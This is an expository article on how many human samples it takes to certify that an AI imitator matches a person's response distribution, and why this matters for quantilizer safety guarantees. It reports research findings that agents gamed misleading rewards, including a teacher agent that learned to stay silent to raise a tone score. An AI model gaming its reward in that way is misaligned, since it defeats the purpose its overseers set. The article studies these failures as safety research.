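# How many samples it takes to test whether two distributions are close, and what this means for certifying an imitator of human behaviour

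## What it means to certify an imitator from samples

Distribution testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many samples it takes to decide whether an unknown probability distribution has some property, for instance whether it equals a second distribution or is far from it. In *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, Canonne (2022) classifies it as part of property testing, the study of algorithms that decide something about a huge object by inspecting only a few parts of it. Canonne also places it at the intersection of learning theory, hypothesis testing and information theory.

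The theory began around 2000, when the computer scientists Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron wanted to test whether a network was well connected. They did this by checking whether a short random walk on it ends at a nearly uniform random place, using counts of how often two walks ended at the same place. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a conference paper from 2000, credits them with the first formal analysis of such counts. It takes up the more general question of whether two distributions over the same n outcomes are close, when nothing is known about their structure and the only access to either is through independent samples. Estimating both distributions and comparing the estimates requires a number of samples at least proportional to n. The paper gives a test that needs far fewer, and much of the later work has gone into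 determining the exact number required.

Classical statistics also has tests for whether two distributions match. Canonne's *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (2020) explains that statisticians have traditionally described how these tests behave as the number of samples grows without limit, and that this description generally holds only once there are more samples than possible outcomes. For open-ended human behaviour, the number of samples never comes close to the number of possible outcomes.

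### A human, an imitator and some records

A person who answers the same question on two different days may answer it differently. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, take this as the starting point for any attempt to simulate people with language models. A diner picks different dishes from the same menu, and a player cooperates in one round of an economic game and defects in the next. The target of imitation is therefore a probability distribution over possible responses, here called H. We can't observe H directly, because each recorded response is only one draw from it.

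A model trained on such records has its own distribution, M. Anyone who runs the model can easily sample M, and can often also see the probability it gives to each response. For the human, only samples are available, and each one takes a person's time. Certifying the model means deciding from the records whether M is a faithful copy of H. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) posed nearly this problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They asked what statistical guarantee anyone could give that a system with a large corpus of questions and one person's answers will answer new questions as that person would. They knew of no work that addressed which imitation tasks allow any such guarantee.

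The usual check is accuracy, which measures how often the model's most probable response matches the recorded one, but this tells an evaluator very little. Take a person who chooses among four options equally often. A perfect copy of this person and a model that always gives the first option will each match the record a quarter of the time, although the second model never gives the other three options, which make up three quarters of the person's choices. Wang and colleagues show that accuracy can even rank the worse model higher when the one recorded response is not the person's most common one. Any useful check has to compare whole distributions. To collect these, Wang and colleagues had 193 annotators spread "probability balls" over the options of 100 survey questions. This method works for a short list of options but not for free text, because nobody can spread balls over every sentence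 a person might write.

All the theory below assumes that the records are independent draws from one fixed H. Real records can mix people, occasions and transcription errors, and Wang's group point out that they typically hold a single observation per context. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) notes that researchers typically take access to representative data for granted, and studies testing when much of the sample is contaminated. Negative results proved for clean records also hold for contaminated ones, because any test that copes with contamination must also work on clean records.

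### Two ways to measure a mismatch

The outcome space is the set of all actions or texts that could occur, n in number. The total variation distance (TV) between H and M is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, where an event is any set of outcomes. It also equals half the sum of the differences outcome by outcome:

TV(H, M) = max over S of |H(S) − M(S)| = ½ · Σ |H(a) − M(a)|

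Suppose a person replies "yes", "no" or "maybe" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the imitator does so with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and TV is half their sum, 0.1. Some papers instead use the ℓ1 distance, which is the full sum, 0.2. If TV is at most 0.1, the probability of any event, including "this reply does harm", differs by at most ten percentage points between the person and the imitator.

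A ratio bound with factor r holds if M(a) ≤ r·H(a) for every outcome a, which means the imitator never produces any outcome more than r times as often as the person does. In the example, the ratios M(a)/H(a) are 0.8, 1 and 1.5, so the smallest valid r is 1.5. The logarithm of the smallest valid r is called the max divergence. The bound doesn't limit how much less often the imitator produces an outcome, so an imitator that never replied "maybe" could still satisfy it.

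TV adds up discrepancies across all outcomes, while a single outcome can break the ratio bound, so an imitator can have a small TV from the person and still satisfy no ratio bound. Suppose the person replies "yes" and "no" half the time each and never "maybe", while the imitator replies "yes" and "no" with probability 0.495 each and "maybe" with probability 0.01. TV is only 0.01, but no finite r works because the imitator sometimes says "maybe" and the person never does. A looser version, the approximate ratio bound (r, δ), requires M(S) ≤ r·H(S) + δ for every set S of outcomes, which allows a small amount of probability in the wrong place. This imitator meets it with r = 1 and δ = 0.01. When r = 1, the condition is the same as TV being at most δ.

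### Testers and what they cost

A tester draws samples and then accepts or rejects. It must accept with probability at least 2/3 when the two distributions are equal, and reject with probability at least 2/3 when they are ε-far, meaning that their TV distance exceeds ε. The 2/3 is a convention, because repeating the test and taking a majority vote can reduce the error probability to any δ > 0. The number of repetitions needed grows only with log(1/δ).

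If the two distributions are neither equal nor ε-far, any answer counts as correct. Without that gap, the problem would be hard simply because tiny differences take huge samples to detect. Wang's group prove that deciding which of two models is closer to a person with K nearly equally likely options can take on the order of K² observations. But the two models in their proof have errors that differ by only about K^(−3/2), which is around a thousandth for a hundred options. Fixing ε removes such near-ties, and the remaining difficulty comes from the number of outcomes.

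The sample complexity of a testing problem is the smallest number of samples with which some tester succeeds on every pair of distributions the problem allows. It depends on n, ε and what the tester knows beforehand.

In identity testing, the tester knows one distribution in full and draws samples from the other. Suppose M replies "yes" and "no" with probability one half each, and ε = 0.1. The tester collects 100 human replies and accepts if between 45 and 55 of them are "yes". If the person is evenly split, this rule accepts about 73% of the time; if the person says "yes" 60% of the time, it rejects about 82% of the time. A hundred samples are therefore enough to give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time in both cases. When the known distribution gives every outcome the same probability, as here, the problem is also called uniformity testing.

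In closeness testing, the tester can only sample from both distributions. The tester no longer knows that M splits evenly, and the counts from both sides are noisy. Taking 200 replies from each and accepting if the numbers of "yes" replies differ by at most 10 meets the requirement. Not knowing M's distribution means the tester needs a few times as many samples when there are two outcomes, and the increase is larger when there are many.

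Neither kind of tester is guaranteed to accept an imitator that is very good but not perfect. Suppose M gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, while the person's are 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11. TV is 0.01, but a tester with ε = 0.1 could reject M every time and still meet its guarantee. A tolerant tester must accept when TV is at most ε₁ and reject when it is at least ε₂. With ε₁ = 0.02 and ε₂ = 0.1, it would have to accept M. Since no trained model will match a person exactly, tolerant testing is closer to what a certifier wants.

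### What a lower bound rules out

A lower bound on sample complexity means that every tester with fewer samples fails on at least one pair of distributions, though other pairs may be easier to test.

A small example shows how such a proof works. Let M give four replies, A, B, C and D, with probability 1/4 each, and let the certifier have a single human record. Consider six alternative humans, each of whom uses a different pair of the four replies, equally often. Each is at TV 1/2 from M. If H is one of these six, picked at random, the record is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, just as it would be if H were equal to M. Under any rule, the certifier's chance of accepting, averaged over the six, is therefore the same as its chance of accepting a perfect match. If it accepts a perfect match with probability 2/3, it must accept at least one of the six with probability 2/3 or more. But it should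 accept each of them with probability at most 1/3.

The rule may work very well against some of the impostors. "Reject on A or B" always catches the human who uses only A and B, and never the one who uses only C and D. It would work well for a certifier who had reason to expect the first human, but the record alone gives no reason to expect that.

According to Canonne, proofs of lower bounds on the number of samples for larger outcome spaces usually use one family of distributions that a tester should accept and another that it should reject. They then show that a random member of one family yields much the same samples as a random member of the other. Almost all of these bounds hold even for testers with unlimited computing power, so a cleverer auditor, or an AI auditor, can't get around them, because the samples don't contain the information needed.

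Other pairs are easy to test. If M always replies "yes", then any human who is 0.1-far from M says something else more than a tenth of the time, and eleven records will contain at least one such reply with probability at least 68%. The certifier rejects if it sees one and accepts otherwise. Eleven records are enough no matter how many replies are possible. Canonne uses the same case, with all the probability on one outcome, to illustrate how far the number of samples needed can fall below the worst case.

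So a lower bound is not evidence that a given imitator is bad. An audit that uses too few samples may still reach the right verdict, but this isn't guaranteed unless some further fact excludes the hard pairs. If M's probabilities are available, the auditor can check them to see whether M is one of the easy cases, but nobody can check H's probabilities this way.

### Why anyone wants the guarantee: quantilizers

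A q-quantilizer is an agent that takes a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by a utility function, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it samples from the best 1%. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) places it between imitation of the base, at q = 1, and maximization, at q near 0. Jessica Taylor proposed the design because an agent that maximizes a slightly wrong utility function can adopt unintended strategies. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, suggests weighting the actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The utility function then steers the agent towards useful results, while the human weighting keeps it to safer and more predictable strategies. The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of sampling from the base.

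A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution. Taylor and colleagues call the choice of base the main problem with quantilizers, because a random action from the base's top 1% should probably solve the task, but sampling from the base should also be safe. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution, and treats a generative model trained on human actions or text as the natural substitute. The trust is then in the human distribution H, but the agent samples from the model M. In Carey's experiments, the quantilizers likewise had human demonstrations to learn from but not the distribution behind them, and he lists this among the sources of error that may compromise the theory's guarantees.

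### The running example

The same example applies throughout. A prompt calls for a six-word reply, with 1,024 possible words at each position, so there are n = 1,024⁶ = 2⁶⁰ possible replies, or about 1.2×10¹⁸. The certifier wants to detect a TV distance above 0.1, and the imitator will be the base of a 0.01-quantilizer.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Possible replies, n | 2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.2×10¹⁸, treated as equally likely |
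| Recorded human replies | 1,000,000 |
| Distance to detect, ε | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer fraction, q | 0.01 |

Treating the replies as equally likely is a simplification, since in practice a few stock phrases take up much of the probability. The uniform case keeps the arithmetic simple, and for a tester that knows M's probabilities it is also, up to a constant factor, the hardest distribution to check against. Assuming a million replies to one prompt makes testing easier than it would be in practice, because real data sets tend to have one reply per context. Even so, those records cover fewer than one in a trillion of the possible replies.

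The theorems establish how the number of samples grows with n and ε, but often don't specify the constant factor. The numbers in later sections omit these constants, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates.

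## How an imitator's errors pass through a quantilizer

To sample from the top fraction q of its base distribution, a quantilizer scales up the probabilities there until they sum to one again. With q = 0.01, each action in the top fraction becomes 100 times as likely as before, except that an action straddling the cutoff gains less. If H is the base and Q is the quantilizer's own distribution over actions, then for every action a

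Q(a) ≤ H(a)/q

Jessica Taylor's safety guarantee follows in one line. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. Let k be the average hidden cost when the human acts, so k = Σ H(a)·c(a). Then the quantilizer's average hidden cost is

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ H(a)·c(a) = k/q

The bound holds even if nobody knows what c is. If the designers are right that the human does little harm on average, it also covers harms they never thought of.

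Taylor also proved that no other strategy can offer a better guarantee without giving up utility. The proof, as Carey restates it, takes any strategy S and finds the action a with the largest ratio S(a)/H(a), called R. Suppose this action has a hidden cost of k/H(a) and all other actions have none. The human's expected cost is still k, but the strategy's is S(a)·k/H(a) = R·k. The worst case therefore depends only on the largest ratio, however closely S follows the human on other actions. If S ever takes an action that the human never takes, the worst case has no limit. Among strategies that keep every ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as this cap allows.

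An agent that almost always imitates the human can still do very badly by this criterion. Suppose it copies the human 99% of the time and takes the highest-utility action the other 1%. If the human takes that action with probability 10⁻⁹, the largest ratio is about ten million, so the worst case is about 10,000,000·k. The worst case for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100·k.

### When the guarantee is worth having

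The argument assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. Carey drops this assumption. He splits an action's true value into the explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they left out. He assumes only that the implicit reward averages at least −k when the human acts.

If the implicit reward can be positive, up to some limit b, the quantilizer can lose as much as k/q + b·(1 − q)/q. At q = 0.01, each unit of b adds 99 units to the worst-case loss. This happens because the human's average loss may be small only when large benefits offset large harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harms while discarding the benefits. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of the design. Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

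If harms have a limit and benefits have none, there is no reason to quantilize. An agent that maximizes the explicit reward can lose no more than the limit, an exact imitator can lose no more than k, and one of these two guarantees is always at least as good as the quantilizer's. If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only an exact copy of the human distribution has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the human and some other action less often. An enormous harm from the first and an enormous benefit from the second can cancel out for the human but leave the strategy with an enormous expected loss. Carey uses this argument against quantilizers, but it applies equally to a learned imitator M. If M differs from the human anywhere, it has no guarantee in this setting, even if nobody quantilizes it.

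Carey's experiments only partly match the theory. He used three games with misleading explicit rewards: a car that earns reward for moving right when its task is to reach a finishing line, a hopping robot that earns reward for leaning forward, and a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers raises the score. Agents that maximized the explicit reward gamed it in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation, quantilizing was clearly better only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two games. Only pinball meets the theorem's conditions. Each quantilizer learned from only the best-scoring demonstrations. At q = 0.01, that meant about 38 of the robot's 3,835.

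From here on, hidden costs are never negative, which is the case where quantilizing has the best guarantee.

### Replacing the human by the imitator

When the quantilizer Q uses the imitator M as its base distribution, the cap becomes Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q, so Q's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times M's. The designers have an opinion about k, the human's expected cost, but not about M's. How far M's expected cost can exceed k depends on what a certifier has established about M and the human's distribution.

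With a ratio bound, M(a) ≤ r·H(a) for every action. Multiplying each side by c(a) and adding up gives M an expected cost of at most rk, and the quantilizer at most

rk/q

If r is 1.5, the guarantee is 50% weaker than it would be for the human distribution, but it still holds no matter how bad the worst action is.

With a total variation distance of ε, a largest possible cost C has to enter the calculation. M's expected cost exceeds the human's by Σ (M(a) − H(a))·c(a). Only actions that M over-weights can make this sum larger. Their excess probability adds up to ε, and each unit of it costs at most C. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most

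(k + εC)/q

The approximate ratio bound, M(S) ≤ r·H(S) + δ for every set S, takes one more step. For each threshold t between 0 and C, let S_t be the set of actions that cost more than t. Under any distribution, the expected cost equals the integral of the probability of S_t as t runs from 0 to C. Applying the bound at every t gives M an expected cost of at most rk + δC, and the quantilizer at most

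(rk + δC)/q

Setting δ = 0 gives back the first formula, and setting r = 1 and δ = ε gives back the second.

Work on copyright uses a bound of the same form. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a generative model with a "safe" model that had no access to the protected work. They limit the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. They show that if this log-ratio also stays close to its average except with probability δ, then the probability of any event under the generative model is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the safe model, plus δ. For example, if the average is 3 bits and the log-ratio stays within 1 bit of it, the multiple is 2⁴ = 16. A limit on the average log-ratio therefore gives an approximate ratio bound only if large ratios are also rare.

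Suppose the human's expected hidden cost is a billionth of the largest possible cost, so k = 10⁻⁹·C, and q = 0.01.

| What holds between M and H | Quantilizer's expected hidden cost, at most |
|---|---|
| M equals H | 10⁻⁷·C |
| Ratio bound, r = 1.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷·C |
| Approximate ratio bound, r = 1.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁴·C |
| TV of 10⁻³ | about 0.1·C |

### The total variation bound is tight

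A tighter proof wouldn't improve the last row. Suppose a single action causes a disaster of cost C and all others are harmless. The human takes the disastrous action with probability 10⁻⁹. The imitator M matches the human except that it moves 10⁻³ of probability from harmless, low-ranked actions to the disastrous one. TV is then 10⁻³, so M would be an excellent imitator by most standards, since its probability for any event is within 0.1 percentage points of the human's.

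Suppose the utility function ranks the disastrous action first, which is the kind of flaw quantilizers are designed to contain. With H as its base, a 0.01-quantilizer takes the action with probability 10⁻⁹/0.01 = 10⁻⁷. With M as its base, the action accounts for 0.001 of the top 0.01 of probability mass, so the quantilizer takes it 10% of the time, a million times as often. This matches the formula exactly, so the bound cannot be improved.

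In general, when the human almost never takes the action, the quantilizer takes it with probability min(1, ε/q). Once ε reaches q, the quantilizer takes it every time, as a maximizer would. In the running example, ε = 0.1 is ten times q = 0.01, so even a test that proved TV to be below 0.1 would leave this quantilizer without any useful worst-case guarantee. To bring the probability back to the order of 10⁻⁷, the certifier would need an ε of about 10⁻⁹. An event of that probability occurs about once in a billion draws, but the certifier has a million records.

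This is a worst case, which occurs only if the misplaced probability falls on actions that are both harmful and highly ranked. If M's errors were unrelated to the utility ranking, misplaced probability would make up about the same share of the top 1% as of the whole distribution, and the quantilizer would take a misplaced action about 0.1% of the time instead of 10%. A certifier can't determine from TV alone which of these situations holds.

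Total variation (TV) distance does no better as a limit on the agent itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider an agent that maximizes utility while staying within a fixed TV distance of its base. They prove that the only actions such an agent takes more often than the base are the utility-maximizing ones, even if the base is a perfect copy of a trusted human. These are also the actions most likely to exploit a flaw in the objective.

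### Only over-weighting matters

When M under-weights an action, the quantilizer becomes more dangerous only through the actions that receive the missing probability. The person in the earlier example replies "yes", "no" and "maybe" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An imitator that drops "maybe" and keeps the other two in proportion says "yes" with probability 0.625 and "no" with probability 0.375. It has lost a fifth of the person's behaviour, but each remaining reply is only 1.25 times as likely as it is for the person, so the quantilizer's worst case rises from k/q to 1.25·k/q.

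Ordinary training mostly penalizes the opposite error. A language model learns by giving high probability to recorded human text, which amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the human from the model:

KL(H‖M) = Σ H(a) · log(H(a)/M(a))

Each term is weighted by H(a), so an action that the human never takes contributes nothing, however often the model takes it. Such an action raises the divergence only by taking probability away from actions the human does take. In the disaster example, if M takes its 10⁻³ evenly from all other actions, the divergence is about 0.001 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), which an evaluator would hardly notice in a training curve.

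Cohen and colleagues prove that even if the human and the agent both diverge little from the model, the agent's divergence from the human can be infinite. Suppose the human never presses a certain button, the model presses it with some tiny probability, and the agent copies the model exactly. The human's divergence from the model is tiny and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the human is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the human never does.

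An imitator can be designed to avoid over-weighting. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a list of models of the human that are still plausible given the records, and gives each action the smallest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose one model on the list gives "yes" probability 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and another gives both 0.5. The imitator says "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.4, and asks the human what to do with the remaining 0.1. If the true human is on the list, then M(a) ≤ H(a) for every action, which is a ratio bound with r = 1. The quantilizer's guarantee then returns to k/q, provided that asking for help does no harm. Any event that can happen when the imitator acts can also happen when the human acts, though the reverse may not be true.

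The human has to be available to answer the imitator's queries. The imitator asks less often over time, and the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum even if it runs forever. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knew how to approximate this imitator with practical computing power. The guarantee also assumes that the true human is among the candidate models, which a finite set of records doesn't establish.

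### Between imitation and quantilizing

The quantilizer is one member of a larger family of agents that trade a score against closeness to a base. Taylor, posting as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, builds the family from the Rényi divergence, which measures the distance of a distribution P from a base B with an adjustable parameter α:

D_α(P‖B) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(P(a)/B(a))^(α−1)], with a drawn from P

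As α approaches 1, D_α(P‖B) becomes the KL divergence of P from B, which is the average log-ratio. As α approaches infinity, it becomes the max divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio. The agent chooses P to maximize the expected score minus γ·D_α(P‖B). A large γ keeps P close to B, so the agent nearly imitates the base, while a small γ lets it come close to maximizing the score.

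At α = ∞ the best P is a quantilizer, with a q that depends on γ, the score and the base. At α = 1, P(a) is proportional to B(a)·e^(s(a)/γ), where s(a) is the action's score. Intermediate values of α give agents between these two. A 0.01-quantilizer multiplies an action's base probability by at most 100, whatever the score, but at α = 1 the multiplier grows exponentially with the score.

Suppose the disastrous action scores 1, everything else scores 0, and γ is 0.1. The action's weight then grows by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. With the human as base, the agent takes the action with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With M as base, the action's weight is 10⁻³ × 22,000 = 22, against about 1 for everything else together, so the agent takes the action 96% of the time.

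This matters because the α = 1 agent resembles real systems. As Cohen and colleagues noted in 2024, the last stage of training for the leading language models was reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that kept them near a purely predictive base model. They also give a reason to expect the base model to assign too much probability to the behaviour an optimizer is looking for. An ideal Bayesian imitator weighs every computable hypothesis about the human and favours the simpler ones. For each hypothesis there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts that the human will pursue the agent's objective to near its maximum. Both fit the records equally well. If the event and the objective are simple to describe, the second hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than the first and keeps a meaningful share of the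 probability. Once the event occurs, the agent can take up the maximizing behaviour with only a small increase in KL divergence. More records help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and the paper proves that this happens extremely slowly.

No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's base model. The agent could diverge from the base by 10 nats over the whole chat in some runs, and by 20 in others. It learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

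Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", and inferred that Mixtral gives this kind of silence too much probability. The inference is plausible, but it rests on their guess about human teachers, not a count. The agent also had more freedom than the quantilizer in the running example, because a q-quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is at most log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. The experiment does support the claim that an optimizer can find simple, unhuman behaviour in a good predictive model and make it common.

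Taylor's post gives an example in which a learned base's under-weighting makes the agent useless. Suppose a human and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them the way a human does. Its imitation of the human will then usually fail to solve the puzzle, and so will a quantilizer built on that imitation, unless q is tiny. With a finite α the agent may solve the puzzle, but possibly in ways far more likely under P than under the base.

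The post also suggests training an approximate quantilizer by drawing actions from P and penalizing the largest ratio among them. This requires the probabilities of both distributions, which are available when the base is M. The penalty keeps the agent close to M but does not establish how far M is from the human. Samples largely cannot establish this either when the distance is measured by ratios.

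### Ratios multiply over a sequence

If the agent instead makes T choices in a row and quantilizes each one separately, it can make each choice up to 1/q times as likely as M does. If M also makes each choice up to r times as likely as the human does, a whole sequence can become up to (r/q)^T times as likely as it is for the human.

In the running example, the reply has six words. A quantilizer that ranks whole replies at q = 0.01 makes any reply at most 100 times as likely as it is under M. One that quantilizes word by word at q = 0.01 can make a reply 100⁶ = 10¹² times as likely, so a harmful reply with probability 10⁻¹⁵ under M could reach 10⁻³. MIRI reports that Taylor had already found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The problem is milder when the choices are independent and each does separate harm, because the harms add up and the total stays within r/q times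 the human's. In text, though, the harm usually comes from the combination of words.

The imitator's own errors compound in the same way, even if the agent quantilizes only once. A ratio of up to 1.5 per word can reach 1.5⁶, or about 11, over six words. Even a ratio of 1.01 per word can reach about 145 over 500 words. A certifier who checks the next-word probabilities therefore needs a bound that tightens as the text gets longer.

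In the Mixtral experiment, Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the chat while keeping the total KL allowance the same. Silent replies were about as frequent as before with an allowance of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The agent used part of the allowance to switch to silence, then almost none to stay silent. They advise developers to limit the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per word.

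A prompt can greatly weaken the guarantee before the agent chooses anything. In a short forum note, Carey models text generators such as GPT-3 as quantilizers, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. Conditioning on a prompt means keeping only the texts that begin with it and scaling up their probabilities, as a quantilizer does with its top fraction. If one human text in a million begins that way, q is 10⁻⁶ and the bound on expected harm is a million times the human average. Carey concludes that any such guarantee is very weak. In the running example, H is already the distribution of replies to one fixed prompt, so k has to be small for that prompt, not just on average over everything the person writes.

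Developers can enforce a limit on how far one model diverges from another over a whole text when they have both models' probabilities. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) does this for copyright. It combines a capable model that may reproduce protected text with a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text, and adopts the condition from Vyas and colleagues that limits the total divergence from the safe model over the entire output. But a certifier who wants to bound M's divergence from H has only a collection of human replies, without their probabilities.

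## Testing human samples against an imitator whose probabilities are known

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a reply a gives M(a), the probability of the whole reply. A certifier with access to these probabilities knows M in full and needs samples only from the human. This is identity testing, the easiest version of the certifier's problem. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020) shows that without these probabilities, the certifier would need on the order of n samples from the model to get by with equally few human replies.

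### A million replies without a repeat

In the running example, M gives each of the n = 2⁶⁰ replies the same probability. The certifier's million human replies form about 5×10¹¹ pairs. If H equals M, the two replies in a pair match with probability 1/n, so with m records the expected number of matching pairs is about

m²/(2n) ≈ 4×10⁻⁷

The certifier's million replies will almost certainly all be different, as the birthday problem shows. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, enough for an even chance that two people share one of 365 birthdays. Repeats start to appear once m is around √n, which here is about a billion.

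Now suppose the person uses only half of the possible replies, and nobody knows which half. TV is then 1/2. The expected number of matching pairs doubles to about 9×10⁻⁷, so the certifier still sees a million different replies. No rule can tell this person from one who uses all the replies, because in both cases every list without repeats is equally likely, as in the earlier example with four replies. Canonne uses this argument to show that any tester needs on the order of √n samples, even to detect a distance of 1/2.

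The argument still works for much worse imitators. If the person uses only 10¹³ of the 10¹⁸ replies, again chosen at random, TV is about 0.99999. The expected number of matching pairs is 0.05, so about 95% of the time the records contain no matching pairs and look exactly like those of a person who matches M.

### Paninski's hard case

The birthday argument gives the √n but doesn't show how the number of samples needed depends on ε. Showing that requires an alternative human who differs from M by exactly ε, in a way that is as hard as possible to detect. Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, builds such a human by grouping the n outcomes into n/2 pairs and flipping a fair coin to decide which member of each pair gets probability (1 + 2ε)/n and which gets (1 − 2ε)/n. Each outcome's probability differs from M's by 2ε/n, so TV is ½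 · n · 2ε/n = ε. With ε = 0.1, the person uses half of the replies 20% more often than M does, and the other half 20% less often.

The certifier may know the pairing and the size of the tilt, but not how the coins fell. A single record is then useless, because any given reply has probability 1/n once we average over its coin. Two records can be informative, but only if they fall in the same pair:

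| Two records | Probability if H = M | Probability averaged over the coins |
|---|---|---|
| A given reply, twice | 1/n² | (1 + 4ε²)/n² |
| A given reply, then its partner | 1/n² | (1 − 4ε²)/n² |
| Two given replies from different pairs | 1/n² | 1/n² |

At ε = 0.1, repeats are 4% more common than under M, and a reply followed by its partner is 4% less common. Paninski writes the likelihood ratio for the whole sample as a product with one factor for each pair. A pair with no records or only one contributes a factor of exactly 1, so a million records that all fall in different pairs give a certifier no evidence either way.

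### How many records the hard case requires

Let L be the probability of the certifier's m records, averaged over the coins, divided by their probability under M. If L were always 1, the records would give no evidence about whether they came from M. A chi-squared calculation measures how far L is from 1 by averaging (L − 1)² over samples drawn from M. Since L averages 1 under M, this equals the average of L², minus 1.

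1. L is an average over sequences of coin flips, so L² is an average over two independent sequences, z and z′.
2. For one record, the product of the two likelihood ratios averages 1 + 4ε²A. Here A is the share of pairs on which z and z′ agree, minus the share on which they disagree.
3. The records are independent, so m of them give (1 + 4ε²A)^m, which is at most exp(4mε²A).
4. A is the average of n/2 fair flips, each worth +1 or −1, so it is usually within about √(2/n) of zero. Averaging exp(4mε²A) over the flips gives at most exp(16m²ε⁴/n).

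The average of (L − 1)² is therefore at most exp(16m²ε⁴/n) − 1. Paninski measures distance in ℓ1, which is twice TV, so his version reads exp(m²ε⁴/n) without the 16. The chance that a tester accepts M and its average chance of accepting the tilted human can differ by at most

½ · √(exp(16m²ε⁴/n) − 1)

A valid tester needs a difference of at least 1/3. Solving for m gives

m ≥ 0.15 · √n/ε²

For the running example, this is about 1.6×10¹⁰ human replies. With the certifier's million replies, the two acceptance probabilities differ by at most 0.00002.

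### Counting repeats is enough

The calculation rules out cheaper tests but doesn't show that any test works at this cost. Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron's original idea of counting matching pairs turns out to be enough. The expected number of matching pairs is about

(m²/2) · Σ H(a)²

The sum is smallest, at 1/n, when H is uniform. If H is at least ε away from uniform, the sum is at least (1 + 4ε²)/n, which is its exact value for Paninski's tilted human. So the tester can count matching pairs and reject if there are too many.

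Suppose the certifier has √n/ε² ≈ 1.07×10¹¹ replies. If H equals M, the expected number of matching pairs is 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 71. The tilted human produces 5,200 on average. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) sets the threshold at 1 + 3ε² times the number expected under M, or 5,150 here. The certifier then accepts about 98% of the time when H equals M and rejects about 76% of the time when the human is tilted.

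The test and the lower bound agree because the excess of repeats grows with m², while random variation in the count grows only with m. The excess is about 2ε²m²/n and the variation is about m/√(2n), so the excess overtakes the variation when m is around √n/ε². The certifier therefore needs many more samples than it takes for repeats to first appear, because measuring a 4% excess takes thousands of repeats.

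Other humans at distance ε produce more repeats than the tilted one, but their counts can also vary more. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that 800√n/ε² samples give the right answer with probability at least 3/4 in every case, once their ℓ1 distance is converted to TV. Their proof needs the factor of 800, but far fewer samples suffice against the tilted human. Goldreich and Ron's own analysis had given √n/ε⁴, which is larger by a factor of 1/ε², or 100 at ε = 0.1. They had required a good estimate of Σ H(a)² whatever its size, but the tester needs a good estimate only when the sum is close to its minimum, where the count varies less. Paninski had reached √n/ε² earlier, for ε that is not too small, by counting the outcomes that appear exactly once.

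Goldreich later showed that a test for uniformity can check any known M, using a constant factor more samples. The idea is to split M's outcomes into slots that are equally likely under M. Suppose M replies "yes", "no" and "maybe" with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The certifier gives these replies 4, 3 and 3 numbered slots, and for each human reply picks one of its slots at random. If H equals M, all ten slots are equally likely. If the human's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the slots are 0.1 away from uniform in TV, which is also the distance between H and M. Probabilities that don't divide evenly require some rounding.

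### A hundred billion replies to one prompt

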